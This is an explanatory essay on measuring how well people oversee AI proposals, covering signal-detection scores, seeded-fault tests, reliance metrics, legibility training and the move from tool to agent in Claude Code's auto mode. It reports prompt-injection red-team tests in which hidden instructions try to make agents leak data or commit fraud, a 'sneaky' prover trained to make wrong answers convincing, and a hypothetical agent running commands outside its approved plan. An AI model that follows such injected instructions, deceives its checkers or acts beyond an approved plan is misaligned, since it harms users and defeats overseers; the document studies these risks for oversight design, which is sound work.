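A reviewer's approval rate doesn't show whether she can tell good proposals from bad ones. Suppose 3% of proposals are bad and she approves 97% of everything, as users of Claude Code do. She may have rejected exactly the bad ones, rejected 3% at random without reading anything, or even approved every bad proposal and rejected only good ones. Blind approval also looks better as the AI improves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, points out that people who accept everything from an accurate system will perform well while merely complying with it.

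### Seeded errors and false alarms

To separate H from F, someone has to know which proposals are bad. The usual way is to plant a seeded error, a fault placed in a proposal on purpose to test whether the reviewer notices it. The testers record the hit rate H on faulty proposals and the false-alarm rate F on sound ones. Signal detection theory turns these into two other numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

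c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reviewer tells faulty proposals from sound ones. At a d′ of 0, she rejects both equally often. If she has no bias toward approving or rejecting, a d′ of 1 means she judges 69% of proposals correctly, and a d′ of 2 means 84%. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence of a fault she needs before she rejects a proposal, so a reviewer with a high c approves readily.

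Anthropic's study of paid testers provides an illustration, with catch rates of about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so the first two rows below substitute 3%, the share of permission prompts that ordinary users reject.

| | Hit rate | Assumed false-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
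| After 50 or more prompts | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| The same, with fewer false alarms | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |

In the first two rows, the testers lost about three quarters of their ability to recognise danger. But the rates come from different populations, and some of the commands users rejected were presumably bad, so not all of their rejections were false alarms.

The last row shows that if tired testers also stopped refusing harmless commands, their sensitivity did not change and they approved more of everything. This matters because the remedies would differ. A clearer prompt might help a tester who can't see the danger, but one who could see it and has stopped looking for reasons to refuse probably needs fewer prompts. Anthropic could have distinguished between the two by also recording how often each tester refused harmless commands.

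### How a seeded test can mislead

If a test counts only the errors caught, a reviewer can get full marks by rejecting everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people use AI, recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and giving candidates credit for leaving them alone. In the database case, the equivalent could be a command that deletes an index, which looks alarming but is harmless if the index is an unused duplicate.

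In a small test, an engineer may also catch all four seeded faults, which makes H 100% and z(H) infinite. The usual correction adds a half to the number of hits and one to the number of faults, so four out of four becomes 4.5 / 5 = 90%, and ten out of ten becomes 10.5 / 11 = 95%. Her score then depends partly on the number of faults in the test, which is a good reason to use more than four.

The share of proposals that contain faults also affects the result. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best criterion depends on how common faults are and on the costs and benefits of each outcome. In a simple version, a reviewer should reject a proposal when the evidence in front of her is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty proposal as from a sound one, where

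β = (1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

and p is the share of proposals that are faulty. Suppose a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, and the reviewer has a d′ of 2. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, β is about 10, and she does best by catching 44% of the dangerous commands and refusing 1.6% of the harmless ones. If the testers seed one command in five, β falls to 0.04. She should now catch 99.5% of the dangerous commands and refuse 73% of the harmless ones.

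Her eyesight is the same in the test and on the job, but a company that reported the 99.5% as its catch rate would greatly overstate the share of faults she catches on an ordinary day. In theory, d′ carries over from the test to the job, unlike the catch rate. Even d′ may fall at work, though, if people who rarely see a fault stop reading.

The planted faults also have to resemble the ones the AI makes, because a test that uses only wrong dates measures only how well people spot wrong dates.

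The same method works when an AI does the reviewing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) plants errors in recommendations and varies how elaborate the accompanying record of work is. One hypothesis is that an impressive record makes errors harder to catch, which would lower d′. The competing hypothesis is that more asserted steps invite more doubt, which would shift the criterion towards rejecting sound work too. The hit rate alone can't separate these effects, because the second would raise it even if the reviewer were no better at telling flawed work from sound work.

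### Taking right advice and refusing wrong advice

Seeded tests measure whether a reviewer finds planted errors. Often she also has her own opinion, and then researchers want to know whether the AI's advice changes it for the better. Counting how often she follows good advice doesn't answer this, since she may have already agreed with it.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have each participant decide alone, see the advice, and decide again. They compute two rates, and leave out the cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start:

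relative AI reliance = cases where she switched to right advice / cases where she was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = cases where she kept her right answer / cases where she was right and the advice was wrong

An experiment tested this with 200 people, who had an AI's help in judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Some participants also saw the words that had most influenced the AI.

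| | Switched to right advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 71.9% |
| Advice with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% |

When people in Schemmer and colleagues' study disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer almost equally often whether it was right (29.6%) or wrong (28.1%). Schemmer and colleagues note that people kept a right answer against wrong advice 71.9% of the time, and interpret this as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. The similar switching rates suggest that people were mostly just reluctant to change their minds. With the highlighted words, they switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.5% of the time. This shows some discrimination, although the increase in switching to right advice was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

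Writing down a first answer can change what people do next. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a method for experiments that did not record first answers. It uses a control group without AI to estimate how many people would have disagreed with the advice. If 60% of unaided engineers choose something other than the AI's plan, and only 30% of advised engineers do, the advice persuaded half of those who would otherwise have disagreed. The method estimates the effect on a group but cannot identify which engineers changed their minds.

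A combined score can also improve simply because people follow the AI more often and the AI is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials. People with a plainer display followed right advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. With a richer display, the rates were 77.4% and 35.4%. The share of trials in which people responded correctly to the advice rose from about 62% to 67%, but d′, which measures how well they told right advice from wrong, rose only from 0.31 to 0.38. If the AI had been right half the time and these rates had stayed the same, both displays would have scored about 56%.

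### Separating too much trust from misplaced trust

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, split a reviewer's losses into two parts. They define her reliance level as the probability that she goes with the AI when the two disagree, and then compare four scores:

- R₀, from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better
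- R, from an ideal decision-maker who picks the better of the two in each case
- Rᵐ, from an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the reviewer does
- B, the reviewer's actual score

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Suppose the engineer and the AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, of which the AI gets 60 right and she gets 40. Always following the AI would score 60, and choosing perfectly would score 100. She follows the AI 70 times, which could score at most 90. But she follows it in 45 of the cases where it is right and 25 where it is wrong, so she gets 45 right by following it and 15 right by keeping her own answer, for a score of 60.

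Her reliance loss is 10 / 40 = 25% and her discrimination loss is 30 / 40 = 75%, so she needs help telling which of the AI's answers are wrong. Someone who looked only at how often she follows the AI would tell her to trust it less, which would address the smaller part of her loss.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on law-school admission questions in which the original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it slightly more than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the lost performance came from accepting the wrong recommendations. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even the ideal chooser barely beat the AI alone, so the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit from combining them.

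The scores can measure money or damage instead of right answers, which suits the deletion plan. R is the weak point because, when every case is unique, calculating it in hindsight gives a better score than anyone could have achieved at the time, which inflates the discrimination loss. The 100 in the example has this fault. Guo and colleagues used the hindsight version for their main results and checked them against a more cautious estimate that grouped similar cases.

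### Deferral when no answer is right

None of these measures works when the index and the server are both defensible choices. A tester can instead randomise which one the system favours for each engineer, as the judgement-calls trial did, and compare the percentage of each group that chooses the index. The gap is 0 points if people ignore the system's preference and 100 if they always adopt it. With 100 engineers in each group, the margin of error is up to 14 points.

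A wide gap may mean that people were persuaded or that they chose whichever option came first. The tester could distinguish the two by randomising the order of the options separately from the recommendation.

She can't get this figure from ordinary records, because nobody knows what the engineer would have chosen if the system had favoured the other option. *Everything but the Software* (2026), a case study of AI-assisted programming, notes that an approval record can't establish that a person weighed the alternatives independently. It proposes that people record the alternatives and their reasons before accepting a recommendation, but doesn't test this. Such a record would at least give an auditor something to compare with the system's arguments.

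### What checking costs

Reviewers can often catch more faults by taking longer, so a catch rate without a time means little. One measure of cost is

minutes per fault found = minutes per proposal / (share that are faulty × hit rate).

If the engineer spends 6 minutes on each plan, one plan in 20 has a serious fault, and she catches 60% of those, each fault she finds takes 6 / (0.05 × 0.6) = 200 minutes of review. That is worthwhile if the fault would have erased the tax records. But if the AI gets worse and one plan in five is faulty, the figure falls to 50 minutes, so a manager who rewarded a low review time per fault found would be rewarding bad proposals.

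Another measure is the time it takes to review a proposal divided by the time it takes to do the task without it. If the engineer could have designed the index herself in 15 minutes, a 6-minute review gives a ratio of 0.4. Reviewing one of the Air Force's batches of 300 battle plans at a minute per plan takes 300 minutes, so the ratio is 20 if planning without the batch takes 15 minutes. Review can still be worthwhile at a ratio above 1 if the proposals are much better than what the person would have produced.

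Measuring d′ at several time limits would be more informative. If every minute of reading gave an independent look at the evidence, d′ would grow with the square root of the time, so a reviewer with a d′ of 0.5 after one minute would reach 1 after four minutes and 2 after sixteen. Real reading is less regular. But if d′ stays near zero however long people read, the fault probably isn't visible in the proposal, and reviewers need a test run or more information rather than more time.

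### Whether the plan that ran was the plan she approved

A good review of a plan protects nobody if something else happens afterwards. Two ratios cover this:

departure rate = actions outside the approved plan / all actions taken

foreseen share = effects that a reader predicted from the plan / all effects observed

Suppose the engineer approves a plan to add an index, and the agent runs 14 commands. Twelve belong to the plan, one reads an unrelated log, and one restarts the database, which takes the shop offline for 40 seconds. The departure rate is 2 / 14, or 14%. This rate counts reading the log and taking the shop offline equally, so testers should also weight departures by harm.

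The departure rate is useless when the plan is vague, because nearly any command, including the deletion, falls within "make searches faster". To measure the foreseen share, testers give the approved plan to engineers who don't know what happened and ask them to list everything that will change. Nobody would predict 1.2 million missing orders from "make searches faster". The testers then compare the lists with the database before and after.

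The comparison has to use the database itself. Zhu and Cai argue that a check should compare the observed state with the objective and constraints that people set, instead of relying on the model's own report of whether it succeeded. They also find stronger evidence that agents have new capabilities than that anyone can verify how agents used them. In a proposal-only system, the same measures apply to the engineer who carries out the plan, because the engineer can mistype a date even when the plan is good.

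### Training systems to be easier to check

Developers can also try to make proposals easier to review by changing what the AI writes. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long, worked through each problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

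They then trained two models against each other. A large model, the prover, writes solutions. A much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The training repeats two steps:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier provers.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.

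The next verifier then trains on the sneaky solutions, so tricks that worked in one round tend to stop working. This is the main difference from training on the approval of a fixed rater, who never learns from being fooled. The ideal result is complete and sound. Completeness means the prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution from any prover of the same kind. In signal detection terms, the verifier would have a hit rate of 100% and no false alarms, even against an opponent.

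The training also helped people check solutions, although it used only a small model as the checker. Over the rounds, contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately, and by the end they found them as easy to check as the original model's. The helpful prover was more accurate than the original model but less accurate than the model trained only on answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

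Whether training worked depended on the gap in ability between prover and verifier. It worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The test in which people judged sneaky solutions came from a pilot study that, by the researchers' own account, had design flaws. The method also needs problems with known answers.

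Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the legibility tax in the 2024 experiment at about 20 percentage points (60% accuracy compared with 80%). They tried to avoid it by using two models. The solver learns only to get answers right, and the translator rewrites each solution so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the answer. They tested small models on 1,024 problems.

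| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| A method like the one from 2024 | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. Kim and Lee did not run tests with people, so we don't know how much easier the checking became. They report that the translations became shorter and better organised. They also suggest that the older method may have done badly partly because their version of it gave the model no room to reason before writing its proof.

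A translator that always keeps the solver's answer could end up making wrong answers more convincing. Kim and Lee try to prevent this by reversing part of the reward when the solver is wrong, so that making a bad solution convincing does not increase the translator's reward. This again requires a known answer. It also works better for mathematics than for plans, since a clear rewrite of the deletion plan may still leave out the tax office.

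### Reviewers whose standards move

All of these measures assume that a reviewer judges by the same standard throughout. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption with 63 researchers at Duke University. Each rated six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea, then did so again a median of 23 days later. The human-written idea was the same both times, and the researchers didn't know it would return.

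The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so this is not clear evidence of a general upward drift. Individual raters were inconsistent. Agreement between a person's two ratings was only 0.59 on a correlation-like measure, and a change of less than about 4.4 points in one person's rating could be noise. The researchers gave qualities such as originality and clarity about the same weight both times.

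Zhang and colleagues also adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first ratings and used it to select the ideas for the second round. The new selection seemed better, but the improvement disappeared when they subtracted the change in the ratings of the repeated idea. A company that tunes its system on last month's approvals and measures success by this month's could likewise mistake a change in how reviewers judge proposals for an improvement in the system.

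A moving standard affects each measure differently.

- In a seeded test, it makes people look less sensitive than they are. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2 in two sessions but is much more lenient in the second, with c rising from 0 to 1.5. Pooling the sessions gives a d′ of about 1.6. Testers should compute d′ for each session separately.
- In a reliance study, some people change their answer without any influence from the AI. A control group that decides twice without advice shows how many.
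- Randomised preferences survive drift fairly well, because it affects both groups alike.
- Review times fall with practice, so a new display can seem faster simply because people saw it second.
- Logs don't drift, but the people who judge whether a command belonged to the plan do.

People's response to algorithmic assistance can change as they get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such assistance dealt with this habituation. They separate the effect of seeing the assistance for the first time from the habituation effect, which is the difference between people who have had it all along and people who get it for the first time today. If a new warning improves decisions by 10 points at first and habituation takes away 8, a one-day trial would measure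 a benefit of 10 points, but the long-run benefit would be 2.

One recommended design gives some people the assistance throughout, never gives it to others, and has the rest start or stop at staggered times. Those who stop show whether people have lost or gained skills. Switching the assistance on and off at random for each decision is common, but it gives biased results when people carry habits from one decision to the next.

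### A test for the slow database

The maker of a coding agent could test whether a prompt that states a command's consequence, such as "permanently deletes 1.2 million orders", helps engineers more than a prompt that shows only the command.

1. On a copy of the database, prepare 60 commands. Ten contain a seeded fault, such as a wrong date or a deletion hidden inside a script. The other 50 are sound, and ten of those look alarming. Run all 60 on the copy beforehand to confirm which ones do damage.
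2. Recruit 112 engineers and randomly give each of them one of the two prompts.
3. Shuffle the commands, with five faults in each half. Tell the engineers that some commands are faulty but not how many.
4. Record each decision, the time it took, and the reason for each rejection. Someone who rejects a wrong date because she dislikes the formatting hasn't caught the fault, so report the catch rate with and without such cases.
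5. Run the approved commands on the copy, and compare the changes with what the engineers expected.
6. Three weeks later, have the same engineers judge a dozen of the same commands again, mixed with new ones, to measure drift.

The number of engineers comes from a standard formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

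n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

seeded faults, if every judgement is independent.

| Change in catch rate | Faults needed per group |
|---|---|
| 17% to 5% | 103 |
| 60% to 80% | 79 |
| 70% to 80% | 291 |
| 75% to 80% | 1,091 |

Ten judgements by one engineer are not independent, because some engineers are more careful than others. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the required number of faults grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% then takes 553 faults per group, or 56 engineers with ten faults each. Measuring habituation would take more people, since only those who start at different times can be compared.

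To interpret a rise in the catch rate, we need to know how often engineers refuse the 50 sound commands. If they refuse 10% of them with either prompt, a rise in the catch rate from 70% to 80% raises d′ from 1.8 to 2.1. If they refuse 10% with the old prompt but 17% with the new one, d′ stays at 1.8, so the new prompt has made engineers more suspicious but no better at telling faulty commands from sound ones. The added suspicion might still be useful for deletions. One command in six is faulty in this test, far more than at work, so the maker shouldn't advertise 80% as the share of dangerous commands its customers will catch.

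The retailer has only one engineer and can't run anything like this, but she could still judge 20 seeded faults over a few months. If she catches 16, her true detection rate is probably between 58% and 92%, a range too wide to show whether a new prompt helped. If she catches 2, her true rate is probably between 3% and 30%, which is low enough to show that the retailer needs some other protection for its records.

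## Why proposal-only systems are given power to act, and which rules resist it

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay Gwern Branwen first published in 2016, predicted that people would replace tools with agents. His economic argument is that people are slow, so a system that waits for them will be outcompeted by one that doesn't. His intelligence argument is that a system becomes more capable when it controls its own computation, data and experiments. If he is right about the second, tools would fall behind even if reviewers worked instantly.

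### People as the slowest step

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. When engineers speed up one part of a process, the parts they leave alone limit the total gain. Suppose a database change takes 20 minutes of work and 10 minutes of review. If an AI does the work s times faster and the engineer reviews at her usual pace, then

total time = 20 / s + 10 minutes.

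| Speed of the work | Work | Review | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 20 min | 10 min | 30 min | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 2 min | 10 min | 12 min | 2.5 |
| 100 times faster | 0.2 min | 10 min | 10.2 min | 2.9 |
| Instant | 0 min | 10 min | 10 min | 3 |

The engineer can review only six changes an hour, so output can't exceed three times the old rate of two, however fast the AI becomes or however many agents run at once. A competitor who skips review could get 30 changes an hour from one agent that writes them ten times as fast as before.

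The incentive to remove the reviewer also grows as the AI gets faster. If the work takes 20 minutes and review takes 10, skipping review saves a third of the time. Once the work is ten times faster, skipping review saves 10 minutes out of 12, or 83%. Gwern points out that a company might then replace its reviewers with an AI that is worse than they are in many respects, just because it is quicker or cheaper.

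His example is the history of "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, the program did most of the playing and the person picked from the moves it suggested, much as the engineer picks from three plans. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing person made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare openings before the game.

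If a person accounts for half the delay in each high-frequency trading decision, speeding up everything else can at most double the system's speed. Gwern thinks no firm could keep many people in that loop and stay profitable, and having so few people there also makes it hard for anyone to step in when something goes wrong. In 2012, Knight Capital, a trading firm he mentions, lost about $440 million in 45 minutes after faulty software began sending orders.

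### How long agents wait at Anthropic

The best data on this bottleneck come from Anthropic, which sells agents and uses them heavily. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own employer's workforce. By August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. The researchers conclude that human attention now limits how much the agents produce.

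About 80% of the time in Claude sessions passed while an agent waited for a person, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. In the 12-minute database change, the agent waits for 10 minutes, or 83% of the time, so the simple model comes surprisingly close. At 80%, an infinitely fast agent would make sessions only 1.25 times faster, while an agent that never had to wait would make them five times faster. (Some of the waiting is presumably lunch, or an employee working out what to ask for next, so dropping review would not recover all of it.)

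The study also estimates that non-technical employees would need about half the working week to read everything their agents write. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the figures by department, assuming a reading speed of 250 words per minute.

| Department | Hours to read one week's agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
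| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who spent ten hours a week reading would get through about 2% of what her agents wrote. Even reading for all 168 hours of the week, she could not finish it. These figures overstate the burden of review, since much of that text is probably intermediate work that nobody has to approve. But they show that she could not supervise her agents by following everything they do.

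She also has trouble deciding what to read first. One engineer complained that agents ask for help with trivial and serious problems in the same urgent tone. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, says agents can't judge when an interruption is worthwhile because they lack a good model of what the person is doing, which he sees as an old problem in automation. Employees have responded by building agents that sort the requests of other agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of interactive sessions spent on managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

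None of this shows that keeping agents busy is valuable in itself, and Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss the question. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), engineers deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code. This is some evidence that quality did not suffer, but engineers chose when to adopt agents, and teams reverse only the mistakes they notice.

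### Longer tasks, and the ones that need judgement

As agents take on longer tasks, each review covers more work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

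A model working at its time horizon fails half the time, so its successes have to be separated from its failures. When a task has a checkable answer, a program can often do this, and an engineer's review adds mostly delay. Other tasks have no such program. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The economic argument for letting systems act is therefore strongest for work that a machine can check, and much weaker where a person is still the best available judge.

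### When a mistake costs more than a delay

Gwern's argument counts the minutes that a reviewer takes. To decide whether she is worth those minutes, a company also has to count the damage she prevents. Let q be the share of proposals with a serious fault, H the share of those that she catches, L the loss from one that gets through, and C the cost of the delay. Review pays for itself when

q × H × L > C.

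Suppose ten minutes of an engineer's time costs $20, one change in 1,000 has a serious fault, and she catches 60% of the faults. Review then saves money on average if a fault would cost more than $20 / (0.001 × 0.6), or about $33,000. A badly chosen index might slow the retailer's database for an afternoon, so she can skip that review. Losing five years of tax records might cost far more than $33,000. Delay is much more expensive in trading, where waiting even a second can lose the whole trade. Drexler made a similar distinction when he argued that people usually have time for strategic decisions.

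The inequality also shows why a company may drop a review that is worth keeping. If customers bear nine tenths of the loss, the company counts only a tenth of L, and review saves the company money only when a fault would cost more than $330,000 in total. Competition makes this worse, since a company that keeps paying for the delay may lose business to one that does not.

In a 2022 essay, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman questioned whether autonomous agents would have such a large advantage. They argued that the world is too chaotic for extra intelligence to help much with plans that span years, and they expected AI's advantage to be greatest in short tasks with clear goals. If so, people who make the long-term decisions and use AI for the short tasks could compete with an AI that plans everything itself.

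Time horizons have grown quickly since then, but 27 hours is still far from several years, and METR's results on judgement fit their view reasonably well. But their argument is about who sets the strategy, so a company could follow their advice fully and still let an agent run every command.

### Agency over computation, data and experiments

Gwern's intelligence argument would apply even without competition. He observes that learning and reasoning involve many choices, such as which part of an input to examine, how long to keep calculating, which examples to learn from, and which experiment to run next. A system that makes those choices well gets better answers from the same resources.

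For example, suppose one of 1,024 successive changes to the shop's software made the order database slow, and every version since has been slow too. A system that picks each test after seeing the last result can start with the middle version and halve the range each time, so it finds the faulty change in log₂ 1,024 = 10 tests. If it has to name all its tests in advance, it may need 1,023.

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, and better wherever acting helps. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, which makes it a tool. He adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when it should not act. The proof compares only the best possible systems of each kind, and it doesn't show how large the difference is or whether the agent is safe to use.

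Many of the choices on his list happen inside the computation. A model can pay more attention to one line of a log, or think longer about a hard question, without any power to change the shop's database. A proposal-only system can have full agency of this kind. It can also run experiments on a copy of the database if its developers give it a sandbox.

Even without a sandbox, the system could propose one test at a time for the engineer to run. It would still need only ten tests, but at ten minutes each they would take her 100 minutes. In this example, the loss of capability is just a delay, so the capability argument reduces to the economic one. The two arguments differ when learning takes a million trials, because no person could run them all. Developers can often run those trials in simulations before anyone uses the system, but a simulation of a stock market or a living cell may be too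 inaccurate to learn from.

The strongest recent evidence for the intelligence argument comes from AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that about 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert to a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. METR's estimate does not compare agents with equally capable systems that only propose experiments, so we can't tell how much of the gain depends on letting AI run them.

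Gwern also questions the distinction between proposing and acting. Google Maps only displays routes, but so many drivers follow them that the software changes the traffic it is predicting. It can even slow everyone down by sending each driver along the route that looks quickest for that driver alone. A tool whose users nearly always follow its suggestions has a good deal of power over the world, even if it can't carry them out itself.

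### Whether Karnofsky's prediction held

Karnofsky thought that a tool with very general intelligence was possible and that it "ought to be our default picture" of how such AI would work. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, one contributor credited him with partly foreseeing generative AI so early, but thought Gwern would be proved right in the end, because people were turning generative models into agents as fast as they could.

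Another commenter thought the debate had missed something more important, and recalled a 2017 story in which a machine told to fill a cauldron goes to disastrous extremes to make sure it is full. The commenter thought a robot controlled by a language model would probably just fill the cauldron, without flooding the room, and stop when asked. Getting such a system to do what its user meant seemed about as hard as explaining it in plain English. If so, turning a tool into an agent is less dangerous than either side had assumed.

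Others were less reassured. One pointed out that a model trained only to predict text can pick up agency and deception from its training data, and that it may show people a misleading selection of actions. This would make the model harder to predict than a program with an explicit goal.

The first version of ChatGPT, released in late 2022, was close to what Karnofsky had described, since it could only answer. He was right that useful general tools were possible. His prediction that they would be the default held up well for a year or two and then failed, at least in programming, where the main products now edit files and run commands. Gwern was right that systems would move toward acting. His claim that tools would also be less intelligent than agents is harder to judge, because the same models are usually used as both.

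Companies that employ large safety teams built agents and sold them as ordinary products. Better security does not address this. Karnofsky had recommended it because he expected anyone who built agents anyway to be reckless.

### How Claude Code stopped asking

Claude Code shows how a product can go from asking to acting in less than a year.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Until March 2026 | It asks before every file write and shell command by default |
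| March 2026 | Anthropic offers auto mode as an option |
| 14 August 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default for new sessions on most paid plans |
| Late October 2026 | Anthropic begins making it the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans |
| December 2026 | Terminal sessions in current versions start in auto mode on every plan |

In an earlier study of 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from Anthropic staff, the average number of consecutive actions Claude Code took without human input rose from about 10 to 21, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Found AI Makes Impractical Work Worth Doing*.

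Users had also been removing the prompts on their own, and 62% had switched off some or all of them at some point. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to approve certain shell commands in advance, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules approved nearly everything, because they covered programs such as Python, whose scripts can contain almost any command.

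Auto mode sets those broad rules aside, so for many users the August change added a check where they had none. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* also lists actions that no mode approves automatically, such as those that a user or employer has specifically marked for approval. The list includes commands that delete certain critical folders, though users can switch off the approval prompt for these in the mode that skips nearly all checks.

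### The safety reason and the commercial reason

Anthropic gave safety as a reason for the change, mainly citing its finding that the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than testers did. Developers can also improve a check quickly. The safety company Apollo Research spent two weeks attacking this one, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the share of those attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

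The commercial reason is speed. Anthropic reports that users at team and business customers that adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). It also says the new default makes it more practical to leave models built for long tasks running for hours. In *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories on Anthropic's site, Vorwerck (2026) writes that human oversight "becomes the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. She reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

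The 25% figure is weak evidence that auto mode raises productivity, because customers chose whether to adopt it and the keenest users may have submitted more code anyway. A pull request is still a proposal that somebody has to review before it joins the shared code, and the figure doesn't measure how many of the extra ones were good.

The safety results justify adding the automated check, but Anthropic could have added it and kept the prompts. There are two real safety arguments for removing them. The average tester caught almost nothing that the check had missed, and prompts drive people to switch off all protection, which the software company Gusto had seen among its engineers. But for an engineer who reads every prompt carefully, removing them mainly saves time, so the reason is mostly commercial.

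Anthropic also published a comparison with OpenAI's Codex, whose optional reviewer agent is called Auto-review. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, tested both products with 72 scenarios containing hidden instructions meant to make the agent leak data or commit fraud. It ran each scenario ten times.

| System | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Codex, full access | 19.03% |
| Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
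| Latest Claude models, checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| Claude models, auto mode | 0% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack with the checks bypassed, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The results are good evidence about the models but poor evidence about Anthropic's check. Codex's reviewer, by contrast, cut successful attacks by 69%. (OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test, which could change its result.)

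The customers in Vorwerck's piece still keep some decisions. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his own coding. One agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he reads each review before it goes out. At the health company Garner, Evan Magnussen set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman, who manages cloud systems at Gusto, checks each action by hand when a session can change live infrastructure.

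Anthropic chose these customers, so they are probably more satisfied than most. Even so, they keep human review where a mistake would be serious or would affect someone else, as the inequality above implies. When working on his own code, Zhou now reviews the finished pull request instead of the commands. The agent acts freely on its own copy of the code but still only proposes changes to the company's shared code.

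### Laws that require a human decision

Gwern expected regulation to slow the adoption of agents but not remove the pressure to adopt them. Some laws require a human decision, though they define that in quite different ways.

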